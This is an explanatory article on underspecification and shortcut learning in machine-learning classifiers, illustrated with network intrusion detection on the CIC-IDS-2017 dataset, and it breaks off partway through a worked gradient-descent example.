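# Underspecification and shortcut learning in classifiers trained on narrow datasets

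## Classifiers, test sets and network intrusion detection

Underspecification and shortcut learning are two explanations for why classifiers often score almost perfectly on test data but do badly when conditions change slightly. Underspecification means that the data and the test don't determine which of many equally high-scoring models training produces. Shortcut learning means that a model relies on an incidental feature that predicts the right answer in that data. Both arise in network intrusion detection, which means automatically spotting attacks in network traffic. A detector scores 0.99 or more on its benchmark, then misses the same attack when someone carries it out with another tool or other settings.

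The score is usually correct. The detector does classify about 99 in 100 of the held-back examples correctly, and it also fails on the altered attack. These results are compatible because a test score supports a narrower claim than people tend to infer from it.

### Classifiers and training

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, that describe something and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "attack" or "benign". To build one, developers collect examples whose labels they know, choose a family of candidate functions, and run a procedure that searches the family for a function that makes few errors on those examples.

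To make "few errors" precise, they choose a loss $\ell(f(x), y)$, which is small when the prediction $f(x)$ matches the true label $y$ and large when it does not. The target is the expected loss, or risk,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)],$$

where $P$ is the distribution that the data comes from. Nobody knows $P$, so training minimises the average loss on the examples at hand as a stand-in. Nothing in the formula refers to why a feature predicts the label. A feature that lowers the average loss is useful to the procedure wherever it comes from.

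Three families of classifier are common in intrusion detection. One is the decision tree, a nested series of comparisons. The first might check whether a connection lasted longer than two seconds, the next whether its average packet exceeded 500 bytes, and so on down to an end point that carries a label. Training builds the tree from the top, choosing at each step the feature and threshold that best separate the classes among the examples that reach that point.

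A random forest averages the outputs of many such trees, each trained on a random portion of the data, so errors specific to individual trees partly cancel out.

A neural network passes the features through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The weights start at random values, and training repeatedly adjusts them to lower the loss.

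### What a test score guarantees

The loss on the training examples is a poor guide to the risk, because the procedure chose the function to fit those very examples. Developers therefore hold some data back. In practice they usually have one dataset and divide it at random, perhaps 70% for training and 30% for testing. This produces an i.i.d. test, short for "independent and identically distributed": the test examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the training examples. The test error is the average loss over the $n$ held-back examples,

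$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

The classifier is fixed before it is tested on these examples, so Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* describes estimating its error as "simply the problem of mean estimation". *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions for $\hat{R}$ to be a valid measure of $R$. The test data must be independent of the model, its examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them.

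The third condition is easy to meet. With 10,000 test examples and a true error rate of 1%, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99 / 10{,}000}$, or about 0.1 percentage points. So if the measured accuracy is 0.99, the true accuracy is very probably between 0.988 and 0.992.

The first condition weakens when researchers try many models on one test set and keep the best. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), if $k$ models are chosen without looking at the test data, all $k$ estimates are accurate to within about $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. A simple strategy that uses earlier scores to build the next model can bias the result by as much as about $\sqrt{k/n}$. For a thousand models and 840,000 test examples, a realistic number for intrusion data, these bounds are roughly 0.3 and 3.5 percentage points. The second is a worst case, and the paper cites replication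 studies that found popular benchmarks still reliable after years of reuse. Test-set reuse is therefore unlikely to explain why a detector scores 0.99 and then misses an attack altogether.

If all three conditions hold, the developer has what *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes as a guarantee about the model's aggregate performance on future data from $P$. Because the guarantee concerns an average, a classifier can fail completely on a rare kind of example without much effect on the score. The guarantee also covers only data from $P$, the process that produced the dataset. If the data came from one network in one week, a random split supports a claim only about more traffic from that network in that week.

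The guarantee does not cover a different network, a different attack tool, or the basis on which the model makes its predictions. D'Amour and colleagues point out that a model can do well in i.i.d. evaluation whatever it has learned, provided its predictions are right on average. Freiesleben and Zezulka propose treating any wider claim as an inference from the score plus further assumptions, and arguing for those assumptions separately. For an intrusion detector, the main assumption, for which a random split provides no evidence, is that the test traffic resembles real traffic in the features the detector uses.

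### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy, the share of all examples that a classifier gets right, is misleading when one class is rare, as attacks generally are. Suppose a network carries 10,000 harmless connections and 100 attacks, and a detector catches 99% of the attacks but also flags 1% of the harmless connections. Its accuracy is 99%, yet 100 of its 199 alarms are false. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) uses the same two rates to illustrate the problem of false alarms.

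| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack connections (100) | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless connections (10,000) | 100 | 9,900 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, here 99/199, or about 0.50. Recall is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, here 99/100, or 0.99. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 0.66,$$

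and it is high only when both are high. The detector's accuracy is 0.99. So is that of a detector that never raises an alarm at all, which is why intrusion researchers tend to prefer F1.

Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If they become ten times rarer while the detector's two rates stay the same, it raises about 1,000 false alarms for every 99 real ones, and precision falls to 0.09. This problem is separate from the one that opened this section, because it arises even when the detector recognises attacks as well in practice as it did in testing. Switching from accuracy to F1 corrects for rare classes, but the score is still an average over the same held-back data.

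### Packets, flows and detectors

Computers exchange data over a network in packets, each with a header (addresses, sizes, control flags) and usually some content. A flow is the set of packets that belong to one connection, which monitoring software identifies by source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. The software then summarises each flow as a row of statistics, called flow features. A basic set has around a dozen features, including start time, duration, packet count and byte count. Extended sets add many more, such as the mean and spread of packet sizes and of the gaps between packets. Goldschmidt and Chudá say flow-based detection is popular because it copes with heavier traffic than packet inspection does and is unaffected by encryption.

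The older way to detect intrusions is with hand-written signatures, which are rules that match known attack patterns. Heartbleed, for example, is an attack on a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. The attacker sends a "heartbeat" request with a small payload and a length field that claims a large one, and a vulnerable server replies with contents of its memory. An analyst can write a rule that flags any heartbeat request whose stated length exceeds its real length. Because the rule follows from how the attack works, an attacker gains little by changing the attacking program. However, signatures are laborious to maintain, because someone has to understand each attack and keep the rules up to date.

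Learned detectors are meant to save that labour. Some model normal traffic and flag departures from it, which is called anomaly detection. Others are classifiers trained on labelled examples of benign and attack traffic, and these are the main concern here. A classifier that works from flow features is given durations, byte counts and packet sizes, but not the heartbeat's length field. Training determines which of these features affect its predictions.

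### Why the traffic comes from laboratories

Such a classifier needs a lot of labelled traffic, but real traffic is hard to share and label. Captures from a working network contain addresses and private content. Owners can anonymise them, but removing the content makes the data useless for some detectors. Labelling is arguably the worse problem. Almost anyone can tell a photograph of a cat from one of a dog, but Goldschmidt and Chudá note that even experts struggle to verify whether a flow is malicious, and that detection tools contradict one another. Traffic that looks harmless may also contain an unnoticed attack.

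Researchers avoid both problems by building a small test network, running scripts that imitate ordinary users, launching attacks themselves and recording everything. No private data is involved, and because the researchers know when each attack ran and from which machine, they can label the flows from the schedule. Goldschmidt and Chudá surveyed 89 public intrusion datasets and found that most contain traffic of this kind. However, this traffic is less realistic. Goldschmidt and Chudá expect the same attack, with the same parameters, to produce different traffic on different networks, and a test network shows how it looks on only one.

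### CIC-IDS-2017

The best-known dataset of this type is CIC-IDS-2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity at the University of New Brunswick. Sharafaldin, Lashkari and Ghorbani describe how they made it in *Toward Generating a New Intrusion Detection Dataset and Intrusion Traffic Characterization*. They built a victim network with three servers, ten PCs and a firewall, and a separate attack network with four PCs. For the benign traffic, they modelled the behaviour of 25 users across web browsing, file transfer, remote login and email, recording features such as the distribution of packet sizes and the timing of requests. A software agent then generated traffic to match.

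Recording ran from Monday 3 July to Friday 7 July 2017. Monday's traffic was entirely benign. On the other days, the team ran attacks at set times, generally using one publicly available tool or a script of their own for each attack.

| Day | Attacks | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Password guessing against file-transfer and remote-login services | Patator |
| Wednesday | Denial of service (overloading a web server); Heartbleed | Slowloris, Slowhttptest, Hulk, GoldenEye; Heartleech |
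| Thursday | Attacks on a deliberately vulnerable web application; infiltration through an infected file | Selenium scripts; Metasploit, Nmap |
| Friday | Botnet; port scans; denial of service from several machines | Ares; Nmap; LOIC |

Some of these runs were short. The timetable in the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* lists 17 minutes for Hulk and two for the SQL injection attack, which inserts database commands into a web form. The team converted the recordings into flows with their own program, CICFlowMeter, which computes about 80 features per flow. They then used the attack schedule to label the flows. The dataset has more than 2.8 million labelled flows and 14 attack categories.

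The dataset became a standard for several reasons. Researchers had long relied on data descended from a 1998–99 military test set, which was outdated and had known faults. The new dataset included recent attacks and encrypted web traffic, and came as tables that anyone could load into a learning program. Sharafaldin and colleagues also reported that it met all eleven criteria of a published framework for judging intrusion datasets, and that none of the eleven earlier datasets they reviewed did. This result carries somewhat less weight because the same three researchers had helped to write the framework. They also judged attack diversity by how many kinds of attack a dataset covers, so a dataset could meet that criterion with only one way of carrying out each kind.

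The paper had 3,264 citations by March 2024, according to *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* by Flood, Engelen and colleagues. The dataset remains in wide use, and *Hybrid Topological Data Analysis and LSTM Networks for Enhanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) still calls it a top standard. Classifiers scored high on it from the beginning, with Sharafaldin and colleagues reporting an F1 of 0.98 for a decision tree and 0.97 for a random forest in their first trials. Flood and colleagues later measured 0.997 on its denial-of-service traffic for LUCID, a neural-network detector.

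In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), which predates the dataset, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked whether such numbers carry over to working networks. They had noticed that network operators hardly used learned anomaly detectors despite years of research on them. Goldschmidt and Chudá summarise the reasons Sommer and Paxson gave: errors have serious consequences, traffic varies enormously, operators have trouble interpreting what a detector reports, and evaluation is difficult, partly for lack of good public data. CIC-IDS-2017 and similar datasets partly filled the gap in public data, but they did little to address the variety of traffic, since each records only the conditions its makers set up.

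Goldschmidt and Chudá report that only a fraction of monitoring teams relied on machine learning in the early 2020s. This low adoption is weak evidence that detectors transfer badly, because the burden of false alarms might explain it even if the detectors recognised attacks well. Research practices are better documented. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that 47% evaluated their system only in the laboratory without discussing its practical limits. In 60%, the data did not adequately represent the problem the system was meant to solve. A high score in such a study does not show how well the detector would work elsewhere.

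## Underspecification: different models with the same test score

If a training procedure could produce either of two different detectors that both score 0.99, the developer cannot tell from the score which one it produced. D'Amour and colleagues argued that this kind of underspecification is a key reason why models perform worse than expected in real use.

### The definition

Their definition concerns a pipeline, which is everything that turns a dataset into a finished model: the family of candidate functions $\mathcal{F}$, the training data, the search procedure and the i.i.d. test. The pipeline looks for a function with low risk $R(f)$ on the training distribution $P$. Usually many functions are about equally good. Write $\mathcal{F}^*$ for the set of functions whose risk is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best available:

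$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : R(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R(g) + \varepsilon \,\}.$$

A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different members of $\mathcal{F}^*$. D'Amour and colleagues compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. The equation $x + y = 10$ has infinitely many solutions, including (3, 7) and (5, 5), so solving it more precisely does not determine $x$.

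Almost every large model is underspecified in this sense, often harmlessly. Two neural networks with different weights may agree on every input that anyone will ever give them. Underspecification becomes a problem when members of $\mathcal{F}^*$ treat inputs from outside $P$ differently and the application needs a particular treatment. Training and i.i.d. testing both measure risk on $P$, so neither favours the member that behaves well elsewhere. The pipeline's choice of member is arbitrary and depends on settings that developers choose for convenience or leave to chance, such as the random starting weights or the size of the training steps. So even if $\mathcal{F}^*$ contains a detector that recognises the attack itself, the developer may well get one that doesn't.

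### Two features that always agree

A detector might receive two yes-or-no features of each flow. The first is 1 if the client keeps its connection open by sending a request in fragments and never finishing it, which is how a slow denial-of-service attack ties up a web server. This is a mechanism feature, meaning that it follows from how the attack works, so it persists when the attacker changes tools. The second is 1 if the gaps between packets match the default setting of one attack tool. This is a shortcut feature, meaning that it predicts the label in this dataset but not in the conditions the detector is meant for.

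Suppose the makers of the dataset used only that tool, at its default setting, and that no benign client has either trait. Then every benign flow is (0, 0) and every attack is (1, 1). Of the 16 possible rules for turning two binary features into a label, four get both kinds of flow right.

| Raise an alarm if | Accuracy in training and i.i.d. test | Attack with new timing (1, 0) | Harmless flow with the tool's timing (0, 1) |
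|---|---|---|---|
| the first feature is 1 | 100% | detected | no alarm |
| the second feature is 1 | 100% | missed | false alarm |
| both features are 1 | 100% | missed | no alarm |
| either feature is 1 | 100% | detected | false alarm |

These four rules make up $\mathcal{F}^*$. If an attacker changes the timing setting, the attack produces flows of type (1, 0). Two of the rules detect every such attack, and the other two detect none.

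More data of the same kind cannot separate the four rules, whether the developer uses it for training or for testing. Every further flow from this source is (0, 0) or (1, 1), and all four rules classify both correctly, so all four have a risk of exactly zero. D'Amour and colleagues describe this as a lack of positivity, a term from causal inference meaning that some combinations of features never occur in the data, which therefore contain no information about how to label them. A single attack of type (1, 0) would eliminate the "second" and "both" rules, and a single harmless flow of type (0, 1) would eliminate "second" and "either", so the two together would leave only the rule based on the mechanism.

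Test scores that are only nearly equal can cause the same problem. If one flow in 10,000 were an attack with unusual timing, a test set of 10,000 flows would contain about one such attack, and the "second" rule would score 99.99% instead of 100%. Few developers would reject a detector over a difference of 0.01 percentage points.

How a training procedure resolves such a tie depends on its details. A decision tree can separate the classes perfectly here with one comparison on either feature, so its choice depends on how the software breaks ties. A linear classifier computes a score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ and raises an alarm when the score is positive. Since $x_1 = x_2$ in every training example, each ordinary gradient step changes $w_1$ and $w_2$ by the same amount, so $w_1 - w_2$ keeps its random starting value. This difference is also the score for (1, 0) minus the score for (0, 1), so the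 random initial values of the two weights alone determine whether the trained detector gives the higher score to the altered attack or to the harmless flow.

The number of tied rules grows very quickly with the number of features. If $k$ binary features always agree in the data, $2^{2^k-2}$ rules fit it perfectly, which is 64 for three features and more than a billion for five. A practical family of functions excludes most of these rules, but CIC-IDS-2017 describes each flow with about 80 features, so many rules could still tie.

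### An epidemic forecast

Underspecification does not require a large model, or even a classifier. D'Amour and colleagues show this with the standard SIR model of an epidemic, which divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered ($R$):

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta \frac{I}{N} S, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta \frac{I}{N} S - \frac{I}{D}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{I}{D}.$$

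The equations have two unknown constants, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so $S \approx N$ and the second equation reduces to $dI/dt \approx (\beta - 1/D)\,I$. Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference.

Take a disease with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$, and another with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. The growth rates are $0.3 - 0.1$ and $0.7 - 0.5$, both 0.2 a day, so infections double about every three and a half days in each. What happens later depends on the product $\beta D$, the number of people whom one case infects at the start. Infections peak when the susceptible share has fallen to $1/\beta D$, and solving the equations up to that point gives a peak infected share of

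$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}.$$

| | $\beta = 0.3$, $D = 10$ | $\beta = 0.7$, $D = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $\beta D$ | 3 | 1.4 |
| Infected at the peak | 30% | 4.5% |
| Infected by the end | 94% | 51% |

Both models fit the early data equally well, but a hospital planner would need to know which is right. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic from these equations, so the model they fitted had the correct form. They then fitted $\beta$ and $D$ to the early infections by gradient descent. The forecasts depended on the starting value of $D$ in the fit, and some predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. Epidemiologists address this problem with outside evidence, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet.

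### Criteria for diagnosing it

One can list $\mathcal{F}^*$ for two binary features but not for a neural network with millions of weights, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled from it. They trained the same model several times, changing only something that should not matter, usually the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They checked that the resulting models had nearly equal i.i.d. scores, then ran stress tests, each designed to check one required behaviour that the i.i.d. test does not.

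Evidence of underspecification comes from the spread between models' stress-test scores. A drop in accuracy that is the same for every model would point to another cause, such as a structural failure, in which the best i.i.d. score is reachable only with a feature that will not hold in deployment. The spread has to meet three criteria. First, it should be large compared with the spread in i.i.d. scores, or with a familiar difference such as the gap between rival model designs. Second, i.i.d. scores should not predict stress-test scores. If the models with slightly better i.i.d. scores also did better on the stress test, they would simply be better models, and the researchers would have defined $\mathcal{F}^*$ too loosely. They measured this with the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. Third, the differences should be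 systematic, meaning larger or more patterned than chance errors on a small test set would produce.

### The experiments

The genetics experiment is the closest real counterpart to the two-feature example. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait from many genetic variants, usually with a linear model. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, which makes them almost duplicate features, so researchers commonly keep one representative from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues used UK Biobank data to build 1,000 scores for eye pressure with randomly chosen representatives, and included the choice made by a standard software tool. All the scores had similar errors on British test subjects, but their errors varied far more on subjects whom the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135. The standard tool's choice was slightly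 better than the random ones in the British group and no better in the other.

A theoretical result concerns random feature models, which are neural networks with one hidden layer in which training adjusts only the output weights $\theta$:

$$f_W(x) = \theta^{\top}\sigma(Wx).$$

The first-layer weights $W$ stay at their random starting values. D'Amour and colleagues proved that, as the numbers of examples, units and inputs grow together, two independent draws of $W$ give models with indistinguishable i.i.d. error. But for any given draw, there is a small shift of the inputs that roughly triples that model's error and leaves the error of other draws almost unchanged. This is a worst case, because choosing the shift requires knowing the model's random weights, but it shows that models with equal risk on $P$ can have very different weak points.

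For image classification, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet photo collection, varying only the seed. They also took one larger network, BiT, already pre-trained by its developers on the 300-million-image JFT collection, and finished its training on ImageNet 30 times, varying the seed and the starting weights for that last stage. The stress tests were corrupted versions of the ImageNet test photos and ObjectNet, a crowdsourced set of photos of familiar objects in varied positions and settings. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

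| Test | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varies more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the ordinary test. A copy one standard deviation above the mean gets about 22% of the pixelated images right and a copy one below gets about 17%, although nothing distinguishes the two beforehand. D'Amour and colleagues found no reliable correlation between accuracy on the corrupted images and accuracy on the ordinary test. ObjectNet is a weaker example of underspecification because the spread is smaller and, for BiT, accuracy has a rank correlation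 of 0.47 with ordinary accuracy, which made the ordinary score a partial guide. The BiT results suggest that a much larger model and dataset do not remove the problem, even though they raise accuracy in every row.

The medical imaging results are mixed. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease performed similarly on photographs from camera types used in training. Their accuracy varied more on a camera type absent from training ($p = 0.007$ for the difference). Two of the copies also differed there in calibration, meaning how well their predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied in accuracy within groups of patients with the same skin type. D'Amour and colleagues examined four such groups and call the analysis exploratory. Chance could explain the variation in three of the groups, and the $p$-value for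 the fourth was 0.03, which is weak evidence after four comparisons.

The language experiments used BERT, a language model that developers first train on a large body of text and then adapt to a task. D'Amour and colleagues trained it from scratch with five random seeds and adapted each version 20 times, for 100 models per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The correlation between the models' ratings and human ratings ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. The stress test measured how much closer a model rated sentences about an occupation, such as "a doctor is walking", to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". The correlation between these gaps and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. Some models relied on gender much more than others, and this had little relation to their accuracy.

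Another task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the ordinary test. They were also tested on HANS, a stress test that a model can't pass by saying "yes" whenever two sentences share many words. Performance on HANS varied widely and had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy on the ordinary test. Accuracy on a stress test of misspelt sentences had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with ordinary accuracy, so the ordinary test gave some guidance about how well a model would handle misspellings.

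The last study used the hospital records of 703,782 patients to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors order blood tests in patterns that reflect both a patient's condition and the hospital's routine, which differs between hospitals. When D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded times of day and removed tests irrelevant to the diagnosis, the accuracy of their 15 models fell and varied more between models. Two models that differed only in random seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients and times. The 15 models' scores on the ordinary test matched less closely than in the other studies, partly because the models included three network designs. In a preliminary follow-up, though, a model trained without any timestamps did equally well on the ordinary test, so the models had not needed time information to reach that accuracy.

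Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, report a similar result for prostate cancer. Clinicians expect that, all else being equal, predicted survival never rises with the stage of the cancer. A neural network and a boosted-tree model (a sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) were trained on the same records, and both violated this expectation in different ways. When the researchers constrained the tree model to follow the directions clinicians expected, its test score did not suffer, so ordinary training had not produced a clinically sensible model even though one with an equally good score was available.

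These results probably understate the problem, because D'Amour and colleagues mostly varied seeds. They expect that changing the optimiser, the data format and other routine choices would uncover a much larger $\mathcal{F}^*$.

### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians had already noticed that many models can perform equally well. They call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. A Rashomon set contains the models of a given family whose loss falls below some threshold. Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally good models make conflicting predictions. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) points out that both ideas concern data from the training distribution, while work on underspecification is about how the models behave on data from outside it.

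The four rules in the two-feature example form a Rashomon set, but they agree on every flow from the dataset, so a search for predictive multiplicity in the test data would find none. Among the image models, two copies of ResNet-50 with almost identical accuracy gave different answers on 16% of ordinary test images and on 51% of the ObjectNet images.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad also proposed measuring the degree of underspecification as the fraction of the model family made up of models that all have low training and validation error and almost always disagree with one another on out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) data. Such data differs systematically from the training data, but the model ought to handle it. Taken literally, this measure is too strict for a two-label task, because at least two of any three classifiers must agree on each input. Their practical measure is more useful. They train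 several models together, penalise them for depending on the same features, and count how many they can obtain without losing accuracy.

Models can also make the same predictions based on different features. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 networks on financial data with different starting weights and compared which features most influenced each prediction. These features often differed between networks with similar accuracy. An analyst who finds that an intrusion detector relies on a sensible feature therefore cannot assume that a retrained version will do the same.

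### Does a better test score predict better performance elsewhere?

If accuracy on new kinds of data depended only on i.i.d. accuracy, every member of $\mathcal{F}^*$ would do equally well there and underspecification would hardly matter. There is substantial evidence for something close to this. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and plotted each one's o.o.d. accuracy against its i.i.d. accuracy. They first rescaled both with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, which stretches out the values near 0% and 100%. On many datasets the points then fell close to a straight line:

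$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{o.o.d. accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{i.i.d. accuracy}) + c.$$

The line accounted for 99.5% of the variation among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, and tested on a later re-creation of it. It accounted for 98.4% on satellite images from later years and 88% on photos from wildlife cameras in new places. Changing the settings, training time or amount of data usually moved a model along the line rather than off it. On such data, choosing the model with the best i.i.d. score is sound.

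Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions, the clearest being Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumours in tissue images and the o.o.d. test images come from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models with 95% i.i.d. accuracy, o.o.d. accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Underspecification appears on such a plot as a vertical band of models with the same i.i.d. score. The four rules of the two-feature example would also form a vertical band, with two rules at 0% and two at 100% on altered attacks.

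Some of the apparent conflict with D'Amour and colleagues comes from the range of models compared. The lines are fitted to models of very different quality, while the reseeded ResNets differ by a fraction of a percentage point on the i.i.d. test. Accuracy can rise steadily from poor models to good ones even when the order among the good ones is close to random, as it is among intrusion detectors that all score above 0.99.

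Miller and colleagues proved, in a simplified model with normally distributed data, that the line appears if the change in the data is independent of the classifiers, but can fail if someone who knows the classifiers picks the change. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a new set of holiday photos, but a much less safe one in security, where an attacker can adjust a tool until it no longer triggers alarms.

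Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) replied more directly in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten Camelyon17 networks with different original seeds and retrained the last layer of each with ten new seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. In nearly all ten groups, i.i.d. and o.o.d. accuracy moved in opposite directions as training length varied. The i.i.d. differences were small, and some of the patterns are visible only on enlarged plots. The trade-off became obvious when they added models trained to depend on different features from one another. They also found inverse patterns to some extent on four of five further datasets.

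Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed these patterns because of the models they compared. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten groups and kept only the models with the full ten passes, the downward slopes disappeared and a vertical band remained. A study that keeps only models with excellent i.i.d. scores cannot discover that some of the discarded models did better on other data. They concede that they cannot say how common inverse patterns are, but they doubt that more data alone would prevent them, since a larger sample from the same source would have the same collection bias.

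Later work has mostly supported their position. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched each o.o.d. test set for examples on which models with higher i.i.d. accuracy did worse. In a chest X-ray task, the correlation between i.i.d. and o.o.d. accuracy was 0.86 on all 71,433 o.o.d. images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The subset with a clear negative correlation covered about half of the test data for a set of comments labelled as toxic or harmless, but only 6% for a set of object pictures in different artistic styles.

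A search for negative correlations will tend to find some by chance, so these figures need careful interpretation. The researchers checked the subsets on models they had kept out of the search, and neither random subsets nor the hardest examples showed the same pattern. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for subsets this large. The subsets still may not correspond to patient groups that a hospital would recognise. One lung-lining condition was present in 68% of the selected X-rays, modestly more than the 61% in the full set.

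In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) question the benchmarks themselves. They derived the conditions under which a change in the data reveals that a model relies on unstable features, and showed that the line disappears when those conditions hold. They then audited the leading o.o.d. datasets and found that most still show the line. They attribute this to the new data mostly preserving the incidental patterns of the old, so that a model that depends on those patterns loses little accuracy. If they are right, the straight lines are real but give little indication of how a model will perform when an incidental pattern breaks.

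Methods that estimate o.o.d. accuracy without labels have the same weakness. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods failed on datasets whose subgroups carried strong incidental correlations, but worked reasonably well on subgroups without them. The developer of an intrusion detector is likely to face the harder case, because a new attack tool changes the timings and packet sizes that were constant in the training data. None of the large studies on either side of this dispute used network traffic.

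## Shortcut learning: why training settles on incidental features

When many rules score equally well on the test, the training procedure returns one of them. Sometimes chance determines which one, as with the random starting weights in the two-feature example. Often, though, training consistently leads to rules that use the same kind of feature, usually one that is easy to extract. If that feature predicts the label only in the dataset, the result is shortcut learning.

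Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data from a different distribution. A shortcut feature is one that such a rule relies on. One of their examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token in the image, and this helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others.

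### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues also built a toy example, in which they trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the positions.

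At least three rules solve the original task: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Geirhos and colleagues place such rules in a hierarchy with four levels, each level a subset of the one before.

| Level | What the level adds | What a rule that gets no further relies on |
|---|---|---|
| All possible rules | Nothing | Uninformative features, such as the presence of any white pixel |
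| Training solutions | Correct on the training data | Overfitting features, which fail on new data from the same source |
| I.i.d. test solutions | Correct on new data from the same source | Shortcut features, such as position |
| Intended solution | Correct on o.o.d. tests as well | (Uses the intended feature, here shape) |

An ordinary benchmark can eliminate rules only down to the third level.

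The network's design helps explain why it used position. It was fully connected, so each pixel had its own weights and a simple weighted sum could detect brightness in a particular corner. Recognising a star wherever it appears takes a more complicated function. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have used this shortcut. They attribute how easy a solution is to learn to the combination of architecture, training data, loss function and optimiser.

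### How gradient descent divides the weight

The preference can be calculated exactly in a linear model with two features. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for an attack and $-1$ for benign traffic. Both features predict the label perfectly, but on different scales, with $x_1 = y$ and $x_2 = 3y$. The model computes a score $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and raises an alarm when $s$ is positive. Training uses the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$, and starts with both weights at zero.

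Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_j = \eta\, c\; y x_j, \qquad c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{ys}},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The factor $c$ is positive and the same for both weights. Since $yx_1 = 1$ and $yx_2 = 3$ in every example, each step adds three times as much to $w_2$ as to $w_1$. After any number of steps the weights are therefore $a$ and $3a$ for some positive $a$.

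| Flow | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack as in training (1, 3) | $a$ | $9a$ | $10a$ | Alarm |
| Attack with the larger feature flipped (1, −3) | $a$ | $-9a$ | $-8a$ | Missed |
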